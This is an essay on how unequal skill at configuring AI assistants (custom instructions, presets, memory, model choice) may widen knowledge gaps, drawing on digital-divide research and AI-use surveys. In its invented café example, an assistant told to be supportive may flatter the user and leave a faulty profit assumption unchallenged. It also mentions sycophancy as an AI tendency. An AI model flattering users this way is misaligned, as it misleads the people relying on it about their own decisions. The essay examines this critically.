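# Unequal ability to configure AI systems and its effects on who benefits

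## Configuring an AI system, and the argument that it divides users

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. Each has a default way of behaving that users can change. A person can tell an assistant to challenge weak assumptions, to say how sure it is, to teach a method instead of giving an answer, or simply to agree. Configuration means any choice by a user that changes how an AI system behaves, whether made in a settings menu or in a sentence typed mid-conversation.

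These choices may affect more than convenience. People who configure their assistants well may end up better informed and less often wrong. If they do, and if most of them already have more schooling or money than average or grew up with computers, then a tool that almost anyone can open would still give most of its intellectual benefit to people who were already ahead. This worry resembles an older one about the internet, where researchers learned to distinguish unequal access from unequal skills and unequal benefits from use. Judging it requires knowing something about what users can change and what companies have already decided for them.

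### What a user can change

The simplest way to configure an AI system is to make a request in a conversation, such as "quiz me instead of telling me" or "give me the case against this". This requires no settings menu and costs nothing, but the request usually stops applying when the conversation ends.

ChatGPT has a text field for standing instructions, which apply to every chat. All users can use it, but those on the Free and low-priced Go plans get 1,500 characters, while those on more expensive plans get 5,000, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. The smaller limit allows about 250 words, far more than a request for criticism needs. Most of what OpenAI suggests entering in its tutorial on the feature, namely the user's job, preferred tone and desired kinds of output, has little to do with the quality of the user's thinking. The exception is its suggestion of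 guardrails such as "Ask clarifying questions if requirements are unclear".

ChatGPT users who would rather not write instructions can choose a preset personality: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI says these change the assistant's style and tone but not its capabilities or safety rules. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI added further controls in December 2025 that let users choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. These also affect only the manner of an answer. For example, OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that a less warm answer should be just as long and complete. None of these controls adjusts how readily the assistant disagrees or how openly it shows uncertainty, so a user who wants to change either generally has to write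 an instruction.

OpenAI's sample answers show, though, that style and substance are hard to separate. When a user asks whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Default sample opens with "Technically… maybe" and the Candid one with "Short answer: not really". When a user is worried about a message that has gone unanswered for an hour, the Default sample starts by calling the worry normal, while the Efficient one starts with "You are assuming intent from silence." A person who picks a preset for its voice may therefore also get a somewhat different judgement. Candid is the closest to a ready-made request for criticism, since OpenAI recommends it for gut checks on plans and drafts.

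Memory differs from other settings because the system fills in much of it automatically. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. When the feature launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles a picture of the user from earlier chats, and in 2026 the company announced a much more capable version in *Dreaming*. This is automatic personalization, in which the system uses past chats or other data to adapt to a user without being instructed to. Users can still configure it. They can read and correct a summary of what the system has gathered, or turn memory off.

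Users can also choose the model and its reasoning effort, which is how much computation it uses before it answers. Higher effort takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner, as Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) explains. Anthropic offers levels from Low to Max in Claude and labels a recommended one "Default". The menus change quickly, so users have to relearn them. In July 2026, paying ChatGPT users chose among the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. By 24 November, OpenAI was moving GPT-6.2 Sol into the main Chat tab, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*.

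Finally, users can connect an assistant to other services. By late August 2026, ChatGPT could work on some websites that require a login, and Plus and Pro subscribers could have it respond whenever a Gmail or Slack message arrived, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Free users could schedule up to three tasks but could not have incoming messages trigger them.

Money as well as skill limits some of these choices. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, after GPT-6 arrived, a Free or Go user who selected "Think" for a hard question got GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that OpenAI designed for speed, while users on higher plans had a slider with levels up to Extra High or beyond. This difference in access would remain even if every user were equally good at configuring AI systems, and it can easily be mistaken for a difference in skill if educated people also subscribe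 more often.

### Whose instructions come first

A user's instructions are never the only ones an AI assistant receives. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The company running the service puts its own text, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, and users normally do not see it. The system prompt may give the assistant a name and a role, describe its tools, prohibit certain topics and set a tone. The model responds to the combination of the system prompt, any standing instructions and memories, the conversation so far and the newest message.

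These texts can contradict one another, so developers train models to follow an order of priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that prohibits copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach. The model refuses because the system prompt takes priority over the user's request.

OpenAI (2025) sets out its own order of priority in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Root rules come first. Nobody can override them, and they mostly prohibit serious harms. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come second, followed by instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and even context can implicitly override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic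 pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

One reason to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's is that developers need to be able to rely on their products. If a shop told its customer service chatbot to discuss only orders and returns, but any customer could cancel that instruction with a sentence, the shop could not rely on the chatbot. OpenAI adds an economic reason, that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That reason is weaker than it looks, because competition discourages excessive restrictions only if customers notice them, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users may not be aware of developer or system messages.

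Neumann and colleagues found that most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and that many tell the model not to reveal them. Nine prompts that Anthropic released average 11,714 characters, nearly eight times what a free ChatGPT user can store as custom instructions. Companies can also change their prompts quickly. Within one week of July 2025, xAI deleted, rewrote and added instructions for its assistant Grok on political incorrectness, humour and independence from the views of its owner, Elon Musk. A user who noticed that Grok had changed would have had little reason to suspect that xAI had edited its system prompt.

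The ranking limits configuration more in some apps than in others. OpenAI has committed not to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose, and it repeats this commitment in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A request for criticism should therefore work there. The same request may have no effect in another company's app that runs on the same model if that company has told the assistant to stay cheerful and on topic.

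A default is the behaviour or setting a user gets without choosing anything. OpenAI calls defaults "overridable starting points" and makes some harder to override than others. Tone can change with the mood of a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity should hold until somebody explicitly asks for something else. The company's stated reason is that these should not change without the user knowing. Its default norms also include avoiding sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as its Model Spec describes.

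### One business plan, three answers

An invented example shows how much a single instruction can matter. A woman with $60,000 in savings wants to open a café. She expects 200 customers a day, each spending $9, on 360 days a year. Rent and wages will cost $240,000 a year, and ingredients will cost a third of sales. She gives an assistant these figures and asks for a business plan.

With no instructions, the assistant writes the plan. It puts her numbers in a table, calculates a yearly profit of $192,000, and includes a paragraph on risks, one of which is that customer numbers may vary. Everything in the answer is correct, given what she supplied.

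Now she adds "push back if my assumptions are wrong". The assistant starts by asking where she got the figure of 200 customers a day, which would mean one every three minutes for ten hours. It calculates that she keeps $6 of each sale after ingredients, so she needs about 111 customers a day to cover rent and wages. With 80 a day, she would lose $67,200 in the first year, which is more than she has.

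In the third version she asks the assistant to be supportive. It praises the idea, takes the 200 customers as given and suggests a launch party. Under OpenAI's stated design, a request for support should change only the assistant's tone, so it should still mention the risk, but more kindly. Models may or may not do this. If they don't, she ends the conversation with the same mistaken belief and more confidence in it.

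The default answer could be much better than in this story. An assistant might question the assumption of 200 customers without being asked, and then her extra sentence would gain her nothing. Telling it to "push back" might also produce objections to sound assumptions as readily as to unsound ones, and someone who has run a café would know which objections to ignore.

### Customization literacy

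The woman needed customization literacy to get the second answer. This consists of knowing that an AI system can behave differently, knowing what to ask of it, being able to put the request into words, and being able to check whether it worked.

Users must first know that they can change the assistant's manner, because a person who takes it for a fixed trait of the machine will never try. System prompts encourage that mistake. Neumann and colleagues point out that users may attribute behavior to the model itself when it actually results from hidden instructions. Users must also know what to ask for, which is difficult. Everybody can tell when an answer is too long, but fewer people notice when the assistant hasn't questioned their premise, and they have to notice or anticipate that omission before they can ask for the opposite. Putting the request into words is perhaps the easiest part now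 that plain sentences work, although "be critical" and "tell me which of my numbers you doubt, and why" are likely to get different results.

Checking whether a setting works is the step people can most easily skip. An instruction can fail because a developer's rule outranks it or because the model does not comply. A saved memory that a user prefers serious replies can also override a personality the user picks later. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT scored 71.3% in 2026 for using memory to follow users' preferences, up from 55.3% the year before, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Users must catch the remaining failures themselves. ChatGPT can list sources of personal information below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. A better check is to open a temporary chat, select "Unpersonalized", which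 shuts out memories and custom instructions, and ask the same question again. Answers vary between attempts, so a user would need several comparisons to be confident that the setting made the difference.

Customization literacy overlaps with prompting skill, the ability to word requests so that they produce good results. Researchers describe prompting as an iterative practice in which people adjust their language to the answers they get. But someone can write excellent prompts for a sales report, with examples and a precise format, and never think to ask whether the report's argument is sound. General AI literacy is broader and covers how AI systems work, where they fail and how they affect society. A person may know enough to explain how companies train language models and still never change a setting.

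The effect of configuring an assistant is hard to separate from the effect of subject knowledge. The experienced café owner hardly needs to tell her assistant to push back, because she would see the flaw in the figure of 200 customers herself. She is also best placed to ask for the right kind of criticism and to judge the response. If researchers find that people who configure their assistants hold more accurate beliefs, part of that difference may come from what they already knew. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning configurations at random in an experiment instead of surveying users about their habits.

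The outcomes at issue are epistemic effects, meaning effects on what people know, how accurate and well calibrated their beliefs are, and how well they reason without help. Beliefs are well calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the things a person feels 80% sure of are true. In the café case, the owner gains knowledge by learning the break-even point, and her calibration improves when she becomes less sure of the 200 customers. Being able to work out the break-even point of her next venture alone is a separate skill, and an instruction to teach might develop it better than an instruction to criticise. These effects can move in opposite directions. If an assistant does all the arithmetic, the owner may get a sound plan but be unable to draw up the next one herself. The quality of a finished document is therefore weak evidence of epistemic effects by itself, because the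 assistant may have done all the work.

### The argument in four premises

There are two standard forecasts about inequality for any new technology. Under normalization, gaps between groups close as use spreads and latecomers catch up. Under stratification, the gaps persist because the groups that started ahead keep finding more valuable ways to use the technology. The argument that configuring AI systems divides users is a stratification argument.

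1. The ability and the inclination to configure AI systems are unequal across education, age and class.
2. Configuration changes epistemic outcomes for the better.
3. AI does not offset this by helping weaker users more.
4. Defaults and automatic personalization do not make the skill unnecessary.

Therefore the gains in knowledge and judgement from AI go disproportionately to people who already have advantages. The first two premises produce a gap, and the other two rule out ways it might disappear. Each premise is a matter of degree, so the conclusion can be true but unimportant. If a well-chosen instruction improves people's beliefs only slightly, even a large inequality in who gives such instructions makes little difference.

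If the first premise failed, configuration might still separate people, but along lines such as curiosity or occupation that do not follow existing privilege. For example, a retired bus driver who likes an argument would benefit, while a busy surgeon would not. The premise also combines ability and inclination, which call for different remedies. Lessons can help people who lack the ability, but they do much less for people who could write the instruction and do not care to. A difference in inclination may also be harder to change than one in skill. Inequality in a feature's early years is consistent with both normalization and stratification, and only whether it persists can distinguish them.

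The second premise can fail if configuration affects only style, since unequal use of it would then matter little. It can also fail if people mostly ask for what they enjoy. If educated people configure their assistants the most and many of them choose flattery, they could make their own beliefs worse while everyone else keeps a more honest default, and the gap would then favor the less educated. For the argument to work, advantaged people have to be better at choosing settings that improve their thinking, which is a stronger claim than that they change settings more often.

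If the third premise is false, the configuration gap still exists, but a stronger effect outweighs it. Some tools raise the performance of weaker users more than that of stronger ones, which is known as skill levelling. If AI assistants do this for knowledge and reasoning, a person with little schooling may gain more from an unconfigured assistant than a graduate gains from a carefully configured one. Overall inequality would then shrink, and the argument would support only the claim that it could have shrunk further.

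The fourth premise is the only one that companies could make false by themselves. Drivers of older cars had to know how to work the choke on a cold morning, until engines began to manage it automatically and the knowledge lost its value. Customization literacy would lose its value in the same way if an assistant challenged doubtful assumptions for everybody and adjusted to what each person needs. But the adjustment could have the opposite effect. A good default treats all users alike, while automatic personalization learns from each user's past behaviour, and a system that learns what a user likes to hear could drift towards agreeing with the people who never tell it not to. The skill would then become more valuable, because users would need it to undo what the system had inferred about them.

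## What research on earlier digital divides found

In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis. It holds that when the mass media supply more information about a subject, people of higher socioeconomic status acquire it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them tends to grow. The gap can widen even when everyone learns something. They used education as their measure of status and limited their claim to science and public affairs news of general interest. They did not expect it to hold for subjects with their own audiences, such as sport, gardening or stock prices.

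They gave five reasons to expect a widening gap. Educated people tend to read better. They already know more, so they are more likely to notice a new report and understand it. They have more acquaintances to discuss public affairs with, and they seek out such news more often. Finally, science and politics appeared mostly in print, which catered to higher-status readers and dropped a topic once it was no longer new, whereas advertisers repeated a message until people absorbed it.

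"Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge" (1970) includes evidence from four opinion polls on whether people would reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated Americans who expected this rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among those with only a grade-school education, it rose to just 38%. But expecting a moon landing is not quite the same as knowing something, and the college-educated group included more young people by 1965.

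A newspaper strike in 1959 made it possible to test the reverse prediction, that taking news away should narrow the knowledge gap. After a week without newspapers, college-educated residents of one community correctly answered an average of 4.51 out of 11 questions on current events, and residents with a high school education answered 4.07. In a nearby community that still had its newspaper, the averages were 5.46 and 4.38. The gap was 0.44 questions without a newspaper and 1.08 with one. But the second community was smaller and better off, and nobody had tested residents of either one before the strike.

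Tichenor and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gave weaker support. Interviewers asked 600 adults in Minneapolis and St. Paul to read two science articles each and say what they remembered. The people quoted in the articles then judged how accurate these accounts were. In all four comparisons, education correlated more strongly with understanding when the topic had already received heavy publicity. But the highest correlation was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the first article people read, publicity made no statistically significant difference.

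### How large the knowledge gap is, and where it comes from

Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, combined the results of studies published between 1966 and 2018. They confirmed that people with more education know more, whichever country the data came from, and that more media information widens the knowledge gap. Television kept gaps about the same, while print and especially online media appeared to increase them. The link between education and knowledge held only for topics that were not politically contested. On contested topics, beliefs may depend more on political loyalties than on schooling.

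An earlier meta-analysis of 71 results from 46 studies found a moderate correlation between education and knowledge. Researchers usually call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate, and at that level education would account for about 9% of the variation in what people know. Such a gap is persistent, but many people with little schooling are still well informed, and many graduates are badly informed.

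The gap could arise because less educated people learn less from the news they read or because they read less of it. Wirz, de León and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, separated these explanations by combining surveys with records of what 403 people in Switzerland and 471 in Germany read online at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The less educated participants read less news, including less about the virus, and knew less about its origin, though not about its severity. But they learned more from the pandemic news they did read than the more educated participants did, perhaps because they had more left to learn. Wirz and colleagues concluded that the gap came mostly from whether people chose to read news.

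An experiment with 123 South Koreans, reported in Yang and Grabe's *Knowledge acquisition gaps*, gave a different result. Less educated participants learned more from a newspaper than from an online news source, while highly educated participants did equally well with both. The format of information can therefore put some readers at a disadvantage even when everyone reads it. But the experiment could not show how much people would have chosen to read, which is where Wirz and colleagues found the larger difference. If the same is true of AI assistants, less educated users may learn as much as graduates from a critical answer but be less likely to ask for one. A default that gave everyone such an answer would then do more good than its critics might expect.

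### From access to skills and benefits

Early research on the internet mostly counted who was online. About 11% of US households had online access in 1994, and 41.5% did by 2000. DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001) argued in *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'* that this count would soon matter less. The first people to get a new technology tend to have several advantages at once, such as a high income, a degree and an office job in a city. But few people have all these advantages, so as the technology spreads it must reach people who have only some of them, and they pass it on. A Hispanic office worker in a rural area might learn to use the internet at work and then teach relatives who do other kinds of work.

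DiMaggio and Hargittai expected inequality to persist in the quality of people's equipment, their freedom to use it as they wished, their skills, the help available to them and what they used the internet for. They compared the internet to education. Once most young Americans finished high school, researchers began to study who got small classes and advanced courses, as well as who attended.

Researchers also warned that companies' decisions could make differences in skill matter more or less. In an analysis of almost a billion queries on the AltaVista search engine, 77% of sessions contained only one query, and 85% of users looked only at the first screen of results. When most people accept the first results they see, the company that chooses those results has much influence over what they learn, and the minority who keep searching gain an advantage only if the first screen is poor. The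 same reasoning applies to the default answers of an AI assistant.

Researchers now distinguish three levels of digital divide:

- The first-level digital divide is inequality in access to a technology, such as having a device and a connection.
- The second-level digital divide is inequality in skills and kinds of use among people who have access.
- The third-level digital divide is inequality in the benefits people gain from use, such as finding a job or paying a lower price.

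The sociologist Eszter Hargittai introduced the second level, skill, in 2002, and van Deursen and Helsper named the third, benefits, in *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (2015). For AI assistants, access includes a subscription to more powerful models, skill includes customization literacy, and benefits include better knowledge or judgement. Those who argue that configuration divides users are therefore claiming that a second-level divide causes a third-level one.

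### Hargittai's test of web users

In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, Hargittai (2002) watched people use the web instead of asking them to rate their own skill. In the summer and fall of 2001, she tested 54 adults from the suburbs of a New Jersey county, chosen at random from people who went online at least once a month for more than email. Of the people she invited, 64% took part, and each received $40. They could use a PC or a Mac and whichever of three common browsers they knew best.

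Each person had to find local cultural events, music to listen to online, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art made by children. They could take as long as they liked. Hargittai sat behind them without helping, encouraged them to keep trying, and used a screen recording to measure whether they succeeded and how long they took.

Half of the participants completed all five tasks, 17 completed four, and the remaining ten completed between one and three. Almost everyone (94%) found the music and the tax forms, but only 61% found the comparison of candidates, the task closest to informing oneself as a citizen. Speed varied even more than success. Among those who completed all five tasks, the fastest took two and a half minutes in total and the slowest took about 30.

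The table below gives averages from Hargittai. The times include tasks that people gave up on, and the education rows exclude people who were still studying.

| Group | Tasks completed (of 5) | Total minutes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–19 | 5.00 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 20s | 4.67 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 30s | 4.17 | 15.7 | 6 |
| 40s | 4.21 | 14.0 | 14 |
| 50s | 4.13 | 19.1 | 8 |
| 60s | 3.75 | 13.5 | 8 |
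| 70 and over | 3.33 | 24.4 | 3 |
| No college degree | 4.13 | 12.9 | 8 |
| College degree | 3.78 | 18.4 | 18 |
| Graduate degree | 4.42 | 12.3 | 21 |
| Online for 0–2 years | 3.18 | 19.6 | 11 |
| Online for 3–6 years | 4.47 | 14.3 | 19 |
| Online for 7 years or more | 4.50 | 10.6 | 24 |

Age made a clear difference, although people in their sixties gave up or finished sooner than people in their fifties. People with only a college degree did worst, while those without one were nearly as fast as those with a graduate degree. Age may partly explain this, since people without a degree were 40 on average, compared with 48 for those with only a college degree and 47 for those with a graduate degree. Comparing the two groups with degrees is therefore fairer, and the group with more education did better. But there were only eight people without degrees, all from a prosperous suburban area, which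 is too few to say much about how lack of schooling affects skill.

Experience mattered most at the beginning. People who had been online for two years or less completed over one task fewer than everyone else, while those with at least seven years' experience completed no more than those with three to six, but did so faster. The newcomers were also older, with an average age of 52, so the effects of experience and age are hard to separate. If experience is the main cause, gaps should shrink as people practise, but Hargittai pointed out that people who find the web frustrating may use it less and so never improve. DiMaggio and Hargittai had considered the same problem a year earlier and observed that most new users do become more competent. They suspected that help from friends, relatives and colleagues was a major reason.

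### Why self-rated skill is misleading

Testing people one at a time is expensive, so most surveys ask respondents to rate their own skills. In *Digital Divide*, Van Dijk doubts that such ratings are valid. Men, for example, rated their own skills higher than women did, but no performance test done by 2017 found a difference. In Hargittai's test, which was typical, men completed 4.26 tasks on average and women 4.19. A researcher who relied on self-ratings would have mistaken a difference in confidence for a difference in skill. The summary of earlier research in *A Pandemic for the Good of Digital Literacy?* (2025) still describes male users as more skilled, and reliance on self-ratings may be part of the reason.

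Self-ratings can also hide a real gap, because people who do not know a feature exists cannot rate themselves lower for not using it. Someone who has never heard of custom instructions might honestly claim to be excellent at using ChatGPT, while someone who has struggled to make them work gives a lower rating. Knowing that a choice exists is a large part of customization literacy, so this problem could easily distort a survey more than overconfidence does.

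### From social position to benefits

Van Dijk places skills in a longer chain of causes. People's personal characteristics and positions in society, such as jobs and households, give them unequal resources, including time, money, knowledge and social contacts. Unequal resources lead to unequal access, which van Dijk divides into four successive stages: wanting to use a technology, obtaining it, learning the skills and using it. The technology's design also affects how hard these stages are. Unequal access then leads to unequal participation in work, politics and social life, which reinforces the original inequalities.

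An office manager may get a laptop, training and helpful colleagues through her job, while a cleaner in the same building gets none of these. The cleaner may be just as quick to learn, but he has to find the money, the time and somebody to ask. A course would solve only part of the problem. He will not enrol if he sees no use for the technology, and he may forget what he learned if he has no chance to practise.

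Researchers have tested the last link, from use to benefits, less often than the others. *Investigating Outcomes of Online Engagement*, by van Deursen, van Dijk and Helsper, used a representative 2013 survey of the Dutch population to measure whether being online had brought people specific benefits, such as a job, a cheaper purchase, a new friend or a political party to vote for. According to van Dijk's summary, young and highly educated people gained more overall than older and less educated people, while men and women gained about equally except in politics. Van Deursen and Helsper concluded that people of higher status benefit more because of what they achieve online, not because they use the internet more extensively. Disabled, retired and unemployed people and caregivers received the fewest benefits, according to a 2016 press release from LSE, where Helsper worked.

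This is the closest precedent for the argument about AI, but it does not prove that skill caused the benefits. The respondents reported their own gains, and a graduate with good contacts might have found a job just as quickly without the internet. Critics also question which benefits researchers count. Helsper has objected that van Dijk's model contains a value judgement about which uses matter (Ireland and Lestari, 2025, *Digital divide*). Chatting with friends may lead to a job, or be worth more to the person than an online course, even if it looks like mere entertainment. The objection is weaker against a study of knowledge and reasoning, which researchers can test directly, though people may still reasonably want other things from an AI system.

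### Ratios and percentage points

One has to decide how to measure a gap before asking which gaps closed. In the following invented example, graduates start using a technology before everyone else.

| Stage | Graduates using it | Others using it | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 2% | 5.0 | 8 |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 30 |
| Late | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 15 |

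Between the early and middle stages, the ratio falls from 5 to 2 while the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 30. Non-graduates are catching up in relative terms, because their use has grown fifteenfold and graduates' use only sixfold. But the groups are moving apart in absolute terms, because 50 in every 100 graduates have started using the technology since the early stage, compared with only 28 in every 100 non-graduates. The gap in percentage points is usually the better measure of how many people are missing out, while the ratio is better for comparing how likely people in each group are to be users.

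By the late stage, both measures have fallen, but non-graduates are now four times as likely as graduates to be non-users (20% against 5%), up from about 1.1 times at the start. A small remaining gap can therefore mean that exclusion has become concentrated among disadvantaged people.

When a technology spreads from almost nobody to almost everybody and one group starts first, the gap in percentage points must grow before it shrinks. A widening gap in the early years is therefore not evidence that the gap will be permanent. The moon polls may have been taken partway through such a process. Tichenor and colleagues had little doubt that the 1969 landing had persuaded people at all levels of education, but they considered it an exception because the media usually lose interest in a topic before everybody has learned about it.

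### Which internet gaps closed

The political scientist Pippa Norris set out the normalization and stratification forecasts for the internet in 2001. Under stratification, advantaged groups would keep their lead in access by moving on to newer and more expensive technology. Van Dijk and Kenneth Hacker argued in 2003 that people needed more than physical access to make a technology their own, so the gap in physical access could close while other gaps remained.

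In North America and northwestern Europe, the gap in physical access between men and women closed. Gaps by income and education began to shrink in richer countries from about 2000 to 2002, as most advantaged people were already online and others caught up. In developing countries, these gaps were still growing when van Dijk wrote in 2017. Motivation to get online also increased. In German and American surveys around 1999, half of the people without a connection refused to get one, whereas by 2012 some 96% of the Dutch population wanted access. In some countries, less educated people came to spend more time online than highly educated people.

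Even among people who were online, those with more education used the internet more for work, careers and study, while those with less education used it more for entertainment, shopping and messaging. Van Dijk expects this usage gap between education groups to be the most persistent. The normalization forecast has therefore been accurate for access and time spent online, while the stratification forecast has been more accurate for kinds of use. The conclusion about kinds of use is less certain, because a survey at one time cannot show that a difference will last. DiMaggio and Hargittai also cited American surveys that showed an opposite pattern, in which lower-income and less educated users were more likely than wealthy users to look for jobs online, though they warned that these early users might not be typical of people who would follow.

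Smartphones made access harder to measure. They brought many people online who had never owned a computer, but a person who has only a phone must write job applications and compare long documents on a small screen, often with a limited data allowance. DiMaggio and Hargittai predicted in 2001 that slow connections and old computers would limit what people could do online, and that the poor experience would discourage them from practising. If the same is true of phones, mobile-only access closes a first-level gap in access but leaves a related second-level gap in skills and use.

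### Education, age and class

The phrase "digital divide" often groups education, age and class together, but they have different effects. Based on performance tests, van Dijk calls education the most important factor and reports that highly educated people do better at all digital skills. He cites Hargittai's 2002 study in support, but the college graduates in it did worse than people without a degree, so the claim depends on later and larger Dutch tests. The claim also fits the knowledge gap research, since people with more schooling have more background knowledge to judge what they find.

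Age mainly affects the skills needed to operate a device or move around a website. In Dutch tests, older and middle-aged people did better than the young at finding and using information, if they could operate the technology. If menus and links held older people back, an AI assistant that they can operate in ordinary language could remove much of their disadvantage and let them benefit from what they know. Hargittai, Piper and Morris, in *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, found considerable variation in internet skills among older Americans, so an average for the over-65s describes many of them badly.

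Hargittai's test could not show why older people took longer, because she tested everybody in the same year. A 70-year-old in 2001 had also spent an entire career without the web. If people become slower or less willing to learn as they age, every generation will face the same difficulty. If the difference is a cohort effect, limited to people born in certain years, it will disappear as younger generations replace them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to follow the same people for years or compare people of the same age in different decades.

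DiMaggio and Hargittai expected generational change to raise internet use. In a survey from 2000, 65% of American non-users aged 50 or under expected to go online, compared with 36% of older non-users. Van Dijk likewise expects age differences in use to shrink as generations change. But a cohort effect can return with each new technology. People who are 50 in 2026 may have learned to use the web at college, but they first encountered AI assistants in middle age, much as Hargittai's older participants did the web. An age gap in configuring AI could therefore appear even if aging did not affect people's ability to learn.

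Class is the hardest of the three to isolate, because income, occupation and education overlap. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying people of similar age and schooling. Among first-year college students, Hargittai found that skill and patterns of web use were correlated with their parents' education, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Communications scholar and Northwestern University professor Eszter Hargittai*. In a study of 270 Americans aged 18 to 26, Hargittai and a colleague found that those with more education and from families with more resources did more online that could advance their careers or increase their knowledge, and that differences in skill helped explain this. Hargittai's *Digital Na(t)ives?* (2010) also found differences in young people's online abilities after accounting for their access and experience. Growing up with a technology therefore does not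 make everyone good at it, and the influence of family background may persist in a new generation and among people with equal schooling.

Demographic groups may still be too crude to describe who uses a technology well. *From the Digital Divide to the Democratic Divide* links the first-level divide to social and demographic factors, but the second-level divide to motivation and skill. In political use of the web, for instance, an interest in politics may matter more than a degree. Configuring AI systems could likewise mostly help people who are motivated to do it, such as a bus driver who enjoys an argument. Such people might be more common among graduates, but the two groups would differ considerably.

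### What generative AI adds

Newspapers and search engines deliver information that somebody has already written, whereas generative AI produces new text for each request. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, Morisco (2026) argues that this creates a new kind of knowledge gap. Since almost anyone can now get an answer, the important difference becomes how well people judge it. Morisco assumes that educated users are more likely to question an answer, compare it with other sources and consider the system's limitations, and that less educated users are more likely to accept it as it stands.

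The proposal is purely theoretical, and Morisco does not test its central assumption. Researchers would have to establish whether education itself changes how people assess AI answers or whether prior knowledge and digital skills explain the difference. They would also need to compare different AI systems and follow users over time, since habits formed with an unfamiliar tool may not last.

Doubt makes people better informed only when it falls mostly on wrong answers, which requires knowledge of the subject or a good way to check. If an assistant answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and a sceptical user rejects ten answers at random, the user will reject, on average, 9.5 correct answers and 0.5 wrong ones. As assistants become more accurate, indiscriminate doubt leads users to reject more correct answers and catch fewer mistakes.

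The original reasons for expecting a knowledge gap also apply differently to AI. An assistant can explain a difficult article in simpler words, supply missing background and answer questions about a topic long after newspapers stop covering it. These abilities could help less educated people most. But people still have to want the information and ask for it, and Wirz and colleagues attributed most of the gap in news knowledge to differences in whether people do so.

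Two people who configure an AI assistant differently can ask it the same question and receive answers as different as the three versions of the café plan. Morisco does not consider this kind of difference. Readers of the same newspaper received the same article, even if they understood it differently. A study that shows everyone the same AI answer and measures how critically they read it would miss the inequality that comes from configuration.

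## Who uses AI and who configures it

The argument's first premise is that the ability and inclination to configure AI systems differ by education, age and class. Researchers know far more about who uses AI than about who configures it, but figures on use are still relevant because people who never use an assistant cannot configure one.

### Use by education, age and income

In 2025, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union used generative AI tools. The rate was 49.0% among people with a degree or other tertiary qualification, 25.7% among those with a medium level of education, such as upper secondary school, and 22.3% among those with less. Watanabe (2026) reports these figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*. Almost all of the gap is between people with a tertiary qualification and everyone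 else, since the rates for the other two groups differ by only about three percentage points.

The gap in AI use between education levels is probably wider among adults who have left education than Eurostat's figures show. Eurostat classifies people by the highest level they have completed, so a 17-year-old who is still at school belongs to the least educated group. In 2025, 63.8% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI, so young people raise that group's average. In Latvia, 42.4% of the least educated group used AI, compared with 33.4% of the whole population, and pupils are the most likely explanation.

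*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, conducted in February 2026. In the table below, lower-income families had less than about $51,900 a year and upper-income families had more than about $155,600, adjusted for household size and local prices.

| Group | Use chatbots | Have heard a lot about them | Have heard nothing |
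|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 44% | 13% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 66% | 5% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 52% | 7% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 35% | 11% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 20% | 30% |
| Lower income | 41% | 36% | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 44% | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 59% | 4% |

AI use differs by 43 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups, and by 25 points between the richest and poorest. Sai Wang and colleagues at Hong Kong Baptist University analysed answers from 10,087 members of Pew's survey panel and found that AI use was more closely associated with education than with income, according to the press release *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*.

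The income gap is also less certain than the age gap. In Elon University's *52% of U.S. adults now use AI large language models like ChatGPT*, 53% of people in households earning under $50,000 used these models, about the same share as among all adults. Elon still describes wealthier and better educated people as somewhat more likely to be users, so the two surveys differ more on the size of the income gap than on its direction.

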